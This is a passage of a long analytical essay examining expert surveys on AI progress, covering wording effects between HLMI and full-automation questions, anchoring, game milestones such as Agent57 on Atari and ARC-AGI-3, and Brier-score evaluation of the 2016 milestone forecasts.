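In a Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 results, Scott Alexander treated the two questions as basically the same and concluded that it is hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion about the date. (He reported the probability of FAOL by 2037 as 20%, but the published figure was 10%.) His conclusion seems broadly right, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation", and Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap.

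One possible reason for the later FAOL dates is the questions that came before. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about an especially hard job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI respondents were not asked these questions first. Alexander made a related suggestion that respondents gave a late date for AI researchers because people know in detail what makes their own work difficult and have only a vague picture of other work.

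Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or a collapse in research might therefore give later dates for FAOL. On the constant-chance assumption, the 2023 respondents gave FAOL about a 16% chance by 2047, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance. If the two events were the same and this clause explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think a major disruption before 2047 at least twice as likely as not.

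The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated give little support to another possible explanation, that "occupations" made them think of physical work and "tasks" did not. In 2023 the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health practitioners, who often work with their hands, came third with 56.

Finally, people may have read FAOL as a question about whether employers would *adopt* the machines. The instructions told them to consider only feasibility, and a reminder appeared just before FAOL, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy. This misreading cannot fully explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates either. In 2016, before seeing the phrase, respondents gave a later 50% date for automating the job of AI researcher (50 years) than other respondents gave for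 HLMI (40 years).

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the differences between the questions always occurred together. Everyone who forecast FAOL had first answered the questions about specific jobs, and none of them saw the clause about disruption. Because people were assigned at random, only chance could have put different kinds of people in the two groups, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all the differences. To separate the causes, the organizers could ask some people about FAOL first, ask others about HLMI after the job questions, and randomly include or omit the clause.

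Some respondents probably did contradict themselves within the FAOL questions. In 2016 the median 50% date was 100 years away for the occupation named as among the last to be automated, but 90 years away for all occupations. Full automation includes the named job, so it cannot happen before that job is automated. Unless different people skipped the two questions, at least a few respondents must have given inconsistent answers.

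Grace and colleagues average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers but report HLMI and FAOL separately. If they treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and weighted them equally, the constant-chance model would put the 2023 survey's 50% date at about 2067. There is no obvious reason to prefer 2067 to 2047, but the choice moves the date by twenty years, much more than any plausible reweighting of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers would.

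### Example odds and small probabilities

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found an even larger wording effect in a study of existential risk. When college graduates estimated the risk from AI as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they saw the odds of some rare events as examples and answered in odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Since the examples and the answer format changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

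Small probabilities are especially vulnerable to this effect. Someone who thinks an event very unlikely, and has never tried to put a number on it, may write 1% or 5% because those are the small percentages that come to mind. Seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance reminds her that she can go far below 1%. A change of five percentage points would hardly matter to a forecast of 50%, but at the bottom of the scale it can separate a serious risk from a negligible one. The effect is therefore a bigger worry for the chance of strong AI within two or three years than for the 50% dates.

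Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar could affect their respondents, but think that expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so giving respondents more examples would probably not lower their estimates radically. This is weak reassurance, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it.

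The 2023 survey varied the wording of its extinction question, but without giving example odds. The median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified human *inability to control* advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%, even though this outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more probable. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference that chance would not easily explain, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version added "within the next 100 years" and had a median of 5%, the same as with no time limit.

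These effects are far smaller than the one Karger and colleagues found, and some changes of wording had no detectable effect. When Grace and colleagues added work on bias and fairness to a list of examples of AI safety research, respondents' views on how much society should prioritize such research did not change significantly (p = 0.564). Wording may affect respondents' answers about their own values less than their estimates of numbers few of them have thought about.

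### Anchoring and accuracy

Anchoring pulls people's answers towards a number they have just seen. Both framings could cause it. For the tasks and occupations, the fixed-probabilities questions described 10% as "a small chance". A respondent who takes "a small chance" to mean something closer to 1% might name the year when the task first seems possible, which would make their 10% date too early. The fixed-years questions could push forecasts later if people treat ten years as the near future and start from a low probability.

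Judging by the 2016 task medians, the fixed-probabilities group may have relied on stock answers. For 13 of the 32 tasks, its median 10% and 50% dates were 5 and 10 years away, and its median 90% date was 15 or 20 years away. These tasks included assembling Lego, writing a hit song and working out the laws of physics in a virtual world. The fixed-years group distinguished much more sharply between the same 13 tasks, giving median probabilities within ten years that ranged from 20% to 65%. For proving publishable mathematical theorems, the fixed-probabilities medians were 10, 50 and 90 years, matching the percentages in the question, possibly by coincidence.

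People may give stock answers simply because they like round numbers, which is different from anchoring. To test for anchoring directly, the organizers could ask some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, then compare the two groups' answers for 20 years. If the probability depended on whether 20 came first or last in the list, that would be strong evidence of anchoring. The mistaken 40 in the HLMI question doesn't provide this test, because everyone in the fixed-years group saw it.

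None of this establishes which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues noted that psychologists who study forecasting use fixed years, while recent surveys on HLMI had used fixed probabilities, but these customs are not evidence of accuracy. The milestones offer a better test because the surveys included each one in both framings. The result would need careful interpretation, though, because the fixed-probabilities group was more confident that most tasks would be feasible soon. That group will tend to score well on a set of tasks that machines master quickly and badly on a set they master slowly, even if neither framing helps people think more clearly.

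## Atari and other game milestones: forecasts and outcomes

Eight of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey were about games. For six of them, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of success has now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The table gives the numbers that Grace and colleagues published. The waiting times run from mid-2016 and, like the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), come from the average of respondents' fitted curves.

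| Task | Answers | Years to 50% | 50% date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds: beat the best players on new levels | 39 | 3 | mid-2019 | No known success |
| Poker: play well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 | early 2020 | Probably met in 2019 |
| StarCraft 2: beat the best players at least half the time, given video of the screen | 24 | 6 | mid-2022 | Not met as worded |
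| Half of Atari games: outperform novices after 20 minutes of training play | 33 | 6.6 | early 2023 | Not demonstrated |
| All Atari games: outperform professional testers | 38 | 8.8 | early 2025 | Met by March 2020 on the usual reading |
| Explain a program's moves to a layman, in any game it plays well | 38 | 10.2 | mid-2026 | Arguably met |
| A random computer game: match a novice after under 10 minutes of play | 44 | 12.4 | late 2028 | Close, for some kinds of game |
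| Go: beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played | 42 | 17.6 | early 2034 | No known success |

Both Atari tasks also rule out game-specific knowledge. Most entries in the last column depend partly on judgment, because few researchers have tried to meet the survey's exact terms.

### The forecasts for all Atari games

Two small groups answered the all-Atari question. According to Grace, 19 people named years, with medians of 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 for 50% and 15 for 90%. Another 20 people named probabilities, with medians of 50% within 10 years and 60% within 20. The published figure of 8.8 years is slightly earlier than the 10 years from each group because it comes from the averaged curves, which a few confident people can shift earlier.

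The two groups agreed about 2026 but differed sharply on the chance of later success if programs were still failing by then. In that case, the first group's median answers imply an 80% chance of success in the following five years, because 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall there. The second group's answers imply only a 20% chance over the following ten years.

DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. A gamma curve fitted to the first group's medians gives about a 3% chance of success that early. The survey counts a task as feasible once a lab is within a year of doing it, so this task must have been feasible by about April 2019. The same curve gives less than a 1% chance of feasibility by then.

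These percentages describe a hypothetical respondent who gave all three median answers. Some of the 19 actual respondents presumably expected success sooner, and respondents may not have subtracted the year that the definition allows.

### How Agent57 beat the testers

Before Agent57, the best programs had beaten the tester on most games and failed badly on the rest. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, beat the tester on 51 games, and that R2D2, a descendant of the deep Q-network (DQN), did so on 52. Some of the remaining games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, require long exploration before any reward. Others, such as Skiing, delay the reward. In Skiing, the player has to pass through every gate on a slope as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the score arrives only at the end of the run.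 A program then has to work out which of its many earlier moves caused a bad result.

For exploration, Agent57 adds a reward for novelty to the reward from the game:

$$r_{j,t} = r^{e}_t + \beta_j\, r^{i}_t$$

Here $r^e_t$ is the change in the game's score at step *t*, $r^i_t$ is the novelty reward, and $\beta_j$ sets how much the novelty reward counts. The novelty reward has two parts. One compares the current screen with earlier screens in the episode, and it fades quickly as the program revisits the same places. The other fades slowly over all of training, as a kind of screen becomes familiar. In Montezuma's Revenge, this rewards the program for entering a new room long before it earns a point.

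Agent57 can use a discount factor much closer to 1 than DQN's when rewards are delayed. At its highest setting, 0.9999, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 97% of its value, compared with about 5% for DQN.

No single setting suits every game. An earlier program that used the novelty reward did well on the exploration games but scored about as badly as random joystick movements on Surround, where R2D2 got the best possible score. Agent57 therefore learns 32 strategies at once, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount, and a separate controller chooses one for each episode. During training, the controller picks at random half the time and otherwise favors strategies that have recently produced high game scores. In a simple game, it can soon settle on strategies that ignore novelty.

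Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the baseline on the game that took it longest. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with the tester's two hours of practice.

### Whether the result settles the forecast

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Grace considered whether the task counted as feasible. She asked whether the opponents were professional testers, whether the program used game-specific knowledge, whether 57 games amount to "all Atari games", and whether the result had any other problems.

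The opponent was a professional tester in at least the 49 games from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. Grace could not tell exactly where the human scores for the other eight came from, but guessed that they met a similar standard. The survey said "testers", while the 2015 paper describes only one, but this seems minor because the question didn't specify how many testers a program had to beat or how good they had to be.

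Whether Agent57 used game-specific knowledge is harder to judge because the phrase is vague. Agent57 acquires such knowledge by training a new network on each game, but human players also acquire it as they learn a game. The phrase most naturally means that the designers must not supply the knowledge. Grace's impression was that they had not, though she said she knew little about the technical details. The Agent57 paper supports her impression, since the program uses the same settings for all 57 games. Go-Explore, another program that passed the baseline, simplified the screen in a way that *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) calls highly specific to Atari.

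The choice of method did reflect a little knowledge of the games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues knew which games earlier programs had failed at, and they doubled the length of the training sequences partly because this helped with Solaris. The program still had to learn Solaris for itself, so this probably doesn't break the rule, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of playing games its designers had never studied.

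Grace thought that respondents had probably meant either the 57 benchmark games or all Atari 2600 games. The answer is yes for the benchmark games, but for all Atari 2600 games it depends on how well the benchmark represents the rest. Fifty of the 57 games were drawn at random from 123 that met the selection rules, and Grace saw no reason why those rules would favor easy games.

If Agent57 would have failed at six of the 123 games, a random draw of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time, so the true number is probably five or fewer. If it would have failed at just one, the draw would have missed that game 59% of the time. The benchmark is good evidence that Agent57's methods work on nearly all of the 123 games, but weak evidence that they work on every one. By 2020, researchers had also spent eight years improving their programs on the chosen games, so the sample was no longer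 a neutral test. Grace considered this too, but doubted that another set of games would have required methods so different that a lab couldn't catch up within a year.

She knew of no other problems with the result but suggested waiting a few weeks in case something came up. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, which still seems right. A strict grader could object that "all" includes the several hundred other games, which nobody has tested. But the survey asked what a lab *could* do within a year, and strict grading would make the forecast depend on whether anyone runs the tests.

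### World records and faster learning

The most persistent objection is that the human tester was too weak a standard of comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues argued in 2019 that claims of superhuman play based on the tester's scores were misleading, because world records are much higher. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeated the argument after Agent57 and proposed world records as the standard.

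By that standard, Agent57 is not especially strong. Its median score is about 44% on a scale where random play earns 0% and the human record earns 100%, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A later program called LBC has a median of about 65%, and no program averages 80%.

This affects the assessment of the forecast only if respondents pictured much better players than DeepMind's tester. Some may have, since "professional" suggests a very strong player and the question didn't mention how little the tester had practiced. If the task had been to beat the record holders, the 50% date of early 2025 would have passed without success, and the forecast would look too optimistic instead of too cautious.

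The question also set no limit on practice, so the outcome stands despite the complaint that 41 years of practice made the contest unfair. Kapturowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, soon reduced the amount needed by modifying Agent57 to learn more from each stretch of play. Their program, MEME, uses each episode to train all its strategies, whereas Agent57 trained only the one that had produced the episode. MEME also reuses old experience more often, with safeguards to keep its estimates from becoming unstable.

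MEME passed the baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Agent57 needed 200 times as many frames on its slowest game. On the median game, MEME needed about a thirty-fifth as many frames as Agent57, and the reduction ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing. MEME still practiced about 900 times as long as the tester.

### Half of Atari games after 20 minutes

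Unlike the first, the second Atari question limits practice: the program must outperform human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training play. Respondents still expected this about two years sooner than beating testers on every game, presumably because doing well on half of the games is much easier than doing well on all of them.

The survey's limit of twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames. Programs that play Atari games usually choose an action once every four frames, so the limit allows them 18,000 decisions. The benchmark closest to this milestone, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, or nearly two hours of play, which is more than five times the survey's limit.

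EfficientZero was the first program to do well on Atari 100k. It learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero outscored the human baseline in 14 of the benchmark's 26 games. Its median score was 116% of the human baseline. DQN, trained on 500 times as much data, had a median of 96% on the same games.

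The median is the most useful figure here because a median above 100% means that the program beat the tester in about half of the games or more. The mean can be high even when a program loses most games.

| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 190% | 116% |
| BBF | 225% | 92% |
| EMERALD | 134% | 51% |
| DreamerV3 | 112% | 49% |
| DIAMOND | 146% | 37% |

BBF ("bigger, better, faster") is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network. It periodically resets parts of that network to prevent overfitting to early experience. The score table in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) shows how a few games can inflate the mean. BBF averaged 371 points in Breakout to the tester's 30, or nearly 1,300% on the usual scale, but reached only about 14% in Alien. It beat the tester in 12 of the 26 games, two fewer than EfficientZero, even though BBF had the higher mean. The figures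 for the last three programs come from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced EMERALD. That paper lists EfficientZero's successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), as the record holder on the benchmark in mid-2025.

Progress since then looks incremental, at least on some of the harder games. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five methods. The best averaged 1,183 points in Alien, almost the same as BBF's 1,173 and far below the tester's 7,128.

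In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox averaged the estimates of five BBF networks in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They ran BBF with less computation than its best published setting and reported the average of the middle half of the scores. The five networks together reached 96% of the tester's level, compared with 84% for a single BBF, but took about eight times as much computing time to train. A single network roughly as large as the five combined reached 72%.

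None of these results settles the survey question, and the mismatches don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. The programs had more than five times the permitted practice, which inflates their scores. The choice of games also favors the programs, because Atari 100k leaves out games that are hard to explore, an omission that Kapturowski and colleagues say such a tight limit on practice encourages. A program that beat people in 14 of these 26 games would need another 15 wins among the other 31 benchmark games to reach half of the 57.

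The human standard, however, is too strict. The "human" scores in Atari 100k come from the professional tester, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) confirms, while the survey asked about novices. Nobody seems to have published novice scores for the full set of games. The survey didn't specify whether its novices also get 20 minutes of practice.

Using a novice's scores as the standard could change the count quite a bit. BBF beat the tester in five of the benchmark's first ten games alphabetically. It would have beaten a novice in seven if the novice gained half as much over random play as the tester did. The gap between novice and tester probably varies a lot from game to game. A novice might well match the tester's 30 points in Breakout, where the first wall of bricks is worth 432, but few would come near the tester's 42,000 in Seaquest.

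A newer way to attempt the task is to start with a general AI model whose training already covered a great deal about games. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) had a language model write a program to play Pong and revise it based on the results. The program reached the maximum score of 21 after 43 minutes of computing time, against the tester's average of about 15. But the experiment covered only three games, and the researchers gave the language model some high-level guidance about each. The survey ruled out game-specific knowledge, and even without guidance, the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes descriptions of Pong.

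General models do less well when they play directly. *AtariBench* (2026) gave nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten 30-second attempts at each of 20 Atari games. The researchers also ran programs trained specifically for 16 of those games, and these came first in 14. The result is weak evidence about whether the survey task is feasible now, because it does not compare the models with novices and stronger models have appeared since.

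The 50% date of early 2023 therefore passed without a demonstration, and there still isn't one. A leading lab could quite possibly succeed within a year if it tried, particularly if it were allowed to train the system on other games first. The survey explicitly allowed this for the random computer game but didn't mention it for the Atari milestone. Someone could test this directly and fairly cheaply by recruiting some novices, giving a program 18,000 decisions on each of the 57 games, and counting the wins.

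### The Atari forecasts in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues asked both Atari questions again in 2022 and 2023. They kept every task from the first survey, whether or not they thought it had been achieved. They slightly changed the background note to the all-Atari question, writing that games like Frostbite had "initially" posed problems for DQN.

Neither forecast changed significantly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among people who named years, the average wait for a 50% chance of beating testers at all Atari games was 0.44 years longer in 2023 than in 2022 (p = 0.70). For the 20-minute task, it was 1.6 years shorter (p = 0.10). Both averages exclude the most extreme answers. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so a group with a fixed date in mind would have shortened its answer by a little over a year, and the 95% intervals for both tasks include a drop of that size. The changes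 for StarCraft, Go, poker, Angry Birds and the random computer game weren't significant either.

Oddly, researchers forecast dates for a milestone that DeepMind had arguably reached in 2020 with Agent57. Many may not have heard of Agent57, since machine learning is a large field and a specialist in medical imaging has no particular reason to follow Atari results. Others may have known about it but read "all Atari games" or "professional game testers" more strictly than Grace did. Asking how many years until a task becomes feasible also implies that it isn't feasible yet, and respondents who half remembered the result might have accepted that implication.

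Asking respondents whether each task was already feasible, before asking for a date, would help to separate these explanations. If most of them didn't know, their forecasts for strong AI can't rest on close knowledge of what programs can do across the field. That would be a reason to trust the forecasts less, but not to think them too late. When a task has already been done, forecasters can only err by dating it too late, so such tasks can't show whether researchers tend to give dates that are too late in general.

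### Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft and Go

Angry Birds had the earliest 50% date of the 32 tasks in the survey, and it is the clearest missed forecast among the games. The player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks in as few shots as possible. The task is harder for a computer than it looks, because the program has to judge from the picture how a pile of wood, ice and stone will collapse and has only a few shots to learn from. The survey required better play than the best humans on levels the program had never seen. By early 2023, more than three years after the 50% date, no program had publicly done this, and there seems to be no report of success since.

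An annual Angry Birds competition has attracted mostly university teams rather than labs with DeepMind's resources, so the task may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. Respondents might have judged the technology correctly and erred only in expecting someone to put in the effort to do so.

The poker forecast was much more accurate. Respondents gave a 50% date of early 2020 for a program that could play well enough to win the main event of the World Series of Poker. In July 2019, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The main event uses the same form of the game, but with larger tables and a tournament structure that changes how players should bet. Pluribus very likely qualifies, because the question didn't require an actual win. Nobody has entered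 a program in the tournament, and luck matters so much over a few days that even the best player in the world would probably lose in any given year.

StarCraft 2 is a science-fiction war game in which both sides build and command armies at the same time, without seeing most of what the enemy is doing. In 2019, three years before the 50% date, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of active players. However, the survey's milestone required a program to win at least half of its games against the best players, and the top league contains hundreds of people who would lose to a world champion. The milestone also required the program to play from a video of the screen. AlphaStar instead received a list of the visible units and their properties, so it did not have to identify them from images.

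In 2020, Grace wrote that researchers seemed close on StarCraft, but that as far as she knew nobody had met the milestone's exact terms. DeepMind moved on to other work afterwards. AlphaStar's level of play suggests that a determined lab could have met those terms by 2022, though no one has shown this.

The Go question is about learning from little data. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, shortly before the survey. According to the survey's background note, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. To succeed, a program would have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after about 4.9 million games of self-play, which reduced the gap with Lee from a factor of about 2,000 to about 100.

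No program seems to have closed the rest of the gap. The respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2034, so there is plenty of time left, but labs have little practical reason to try. A Go program can play itself millions of times at modest cost. Learning from fewer attempts matters much more for robots, which learn slowly and break things. It is also unclear from the question whether a program could read Go books first, as people do.

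The remaining milestone requires a system to explain a program's choice of moves, in any game the program plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman." Judging the explanation by how it feels to a layman makes the task much easier. Current language models can write a clear and plausible commentary on most games, and a layman will often find it satisfying. The commentary may not give the real reason for a move, especially when a separate program that doesn't use language chose the move, but the milestone doesn't require the real reason. The task was therefore arguably feasible by the 50% date in 2026.

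### Unfamiliar computer games

In the most general of the game tasks, a system must play a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a hard one, as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games beforehand. Programs like DQN and Agent57 are almost useless for this because they learn each game from scratch.

People starting a new game already recognize doors, keys and enemies, and expect falling to be bad. Lake and colleagues used Frostbite to make this point in 2016, and general AI models now bring similar knowledge to a new game. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared people learning new games with several kinds of AI system. It found that the leading reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering, followed a course of learning similar to people's, while deep reinforcement learning programs did not.

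How well general models play depends heavily on the test. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) tested them on 100 games made for people. They scored close to zero on 30% to 40% of the games and beat the median player on only a handful, mostly casual games where a simple strategy works if the player is quick. They did worst on games that demand several abilities at once, such as remembering a map while planning and reacting in time.

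Results on another test changed much faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of colored squares and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses, compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

$$\text{score for a level} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

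The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that is as efficient as the person gets 100%, one that finishes every level with twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Squaring therefore sharply lowers the scores of models that rely on aimless trial and error. The human figure comes from the better half of the first-time players, so the standard is at least as high as the survey's novice standard.

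When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best verified score on its non-public games was 0.51% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By July it was 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In early December, ARC Prize's 2026 results put GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

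Part of this rise came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had been losing its earlier reasoning as it played. Keeping that reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled the model's score. With both changes, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

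Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a working program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This brought the score on the public games to about 99% without changing the models.

The best set-up is the fair one for judging the survey question, since a lab trying to do the task would choose it. It must not contain the answers to particular games, but a general instruction to write down the rules and test them seems no different from good advice to a human player.

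The puzzle games are still a narrow sample of computer games. Unlike driving or fighting games, they wait for the player to move, so a model can think for minutes about a single action. The survey allowed ten minutes of *game time*, which might mean that the clock stops while the game is paused for the model to think. If so, slow thinking is no handicap in learning any game that the system can pause, and models may already be close to the milestone. If the system has to keep up with the game as a novice would, the February results are more relevant, and those models were far from the milestone.

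The average curve for this task reaches 50% in late 2028. That date no longer looks early because the puzzle scores rose so quickly during 2026, but someone would still have to run the test on randomly chosen games, including fast ones.

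## How accurate the milestone forecasts were

A single game can show that respondents were wrong about that game, but judging them as forecasters takes a score over many questions. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

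In 2016, the median respondent who named years gave a 90% chance that a program could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years. Pluribus probably met that standard in 2019, so the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If no program had managed it, the same forecast would have scored 0.81, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to add any information.

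### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In February 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, scored all 32 milestones in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The researcher did the work quickly and warned that it was less carefully checked than the group's research reports.

The researcher looked for tasks that someone had publicly done by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. He compared them with the forecasts for 5.5 years, to allow for the year in the survey's definition of "feasible". He used only the medians from respondents who named years, because the others had answered for ten years and beyond. He did not fit curves, so if the medians were 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he counted the forecast as 10%. He raised any lower forecast to 10%.

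He judged that ten tasks had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. Sorting his verdicts by forecast gives this:

| Chance given for 5.5 years | Tasks | Judged achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts' Brier score was 0.21. To test whether a faster or slower forecast would have done better, the researcher rescaled all the waiting times. Multiplying them by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse, so the experts seem to have had the overall pace about right.

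He also shuffled the forecast dates among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But that score came from a single shuffle, and it makes the experts look better than they should. Many shuffles of the same rounded forecasts would average about 0.27, and roughly one in nine would score at least as well as the experts. Giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. So the experts were good at predicting how many tasks would be achieved but had only a faint idea which ones.

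Over 70% of the experts' total penalty comes from six tasks that AI achieved despite a forecast of only 10% for each: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining a program's moves in a game.

The score is also sensitive to the verdicts. The researcher first published 0.19, but after a comment from Scott Alexander he changed two verdicts, counting explaining moves as achieved and StarCraft as not achieved. Only the first change raised the score, since a 50% forecast like the one for StarCraft scores 0.25 either way. The Python task could also be judged not achieved, because it assumed a system given only a description of a sorted list and some examples, and language models have read a great deal of sorting code in training. That verdict would bring the score back to 0.19.

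The rounding helped the experts on Angry Birds, although the researcher thought it was unfair to them. Their medians were 50% at four years and 90% at six, so a straight line between the two gives 80% at 5.5 years. Using that figure would have raised their penalty from 0.25 to 0.64.

In mid-2026 the ten-year mark passed for every task, so the answers of respondents who gave probabilities can now be scored too, but nobody seems to have published an update.

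### Late games and early Atari

The researcher also concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts predicted in text and coding, but slower in games and robotics. The finding on games seems inconsistent with Agent57's early success on Atari.

Part of the conflict is over whether the all-Atari task was achieved. Rethink Priorities marked it as not achieved. Horowitz and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, marked it as achieved, citing Agent57, and on the usual reading they were right. Changing that verdict worsens the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24. Commenters on the forum post also agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had met the high school essay milestone. Changing both verdicts gives 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

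The games' different conditions explain the rest of the conflict. The all-Atari task put no limit on practice. The games that were overdue in 2023 restricted practice (the 20-minute Atari task) or what the program could see (StarCraft), or attracted little effort (Angry Birds). Respondents may have underestimated what a well-funded lab could do with unlimited practice, and expected programs to learn from limited practice sooner than they did. The evidence that robotics lagged is weaker than the summary suggests. Robots had done none of the three robotics tasks by 2023, but only laundry folding had reached its 50% date.

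The size of the experts' error on Atari depends on how their answers are combined. Horowitz's team reanalyzed the 2016 data and got a 50% date of early 2025, five years after Agent57, by averaging everyone's curves as Grace and colleagues did. Taking the median of the numbers that define each curve moved the date to late 2033, more than thirteen years after Agent57. The team preferred the median method because it had been more accurate in other studies and is less sensitive to outliers. Respondents to the 2019 survey put the 50% date in 2023 or 2024, even though they answered only about half a year before Agent57 appeared.

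How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are checked. Horowitz's team counted two milestones as met by the start of 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT came out, while the 2016 forecasts implied about four (95% interval 1 to 7). At that point the experts looked, if anything, a little too optimistic.

### Alexander's two verdicts

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for Asterisk magazine in 2023, graded the same 32 milestones by the median 50% date. He found six forecasts too early and six too late, and called the overall result "just right." Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range. (He too marked all-Atari as unmet, but his table describes the opponents as the best human players, a much higher bar than the survey's testers.)

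The 2022 survey made Alexander doubt this. By his count, nine tasks had happened earlier than the new 50% dates and none later. That count makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest of the new dates was 2024 and no task could have been late when he was writing. The stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

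Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey went out. Respondents predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. Questions about past achievements might have confused them, but five other tasks avoid that problem. Alexander's judges credited these to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for the five were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Respondents also did poorly at predicting which tasks would be done first. The correlation between how soon they expected a task and whether it had been done was only 0.1 or 0.2.

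In Alexander's explanation, people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. They give six or ten years for a task that seems hard but not hopeless, whatever the year of the survey. Those estimates happened to be about right in the 2016 survey but not in the 2022 one. Many tasks in 2016 received stock answers of 5, 10, and 15 or 20 years, which fits this explanation well.

He also points out that the typical 50% date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. This is weaker evidence, because a sensible forecast for an unfinished task should move later as time passes. If a task has the same chance of being done each year, its 50% date moves a full year later for every year without success. Moving the date later is clearly a mistake only for tasks that somebody has already done.

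On balance, the 2022 results weaken the case that the 2016 respondents succeeded through skill. A similar group, asked the same questions, missed milestones that were three months away or had already been reached, so luck is a plausible reason for the earlier success. Both groups could still have known something about the average pace of progress, which is all that the 2016 score supports.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

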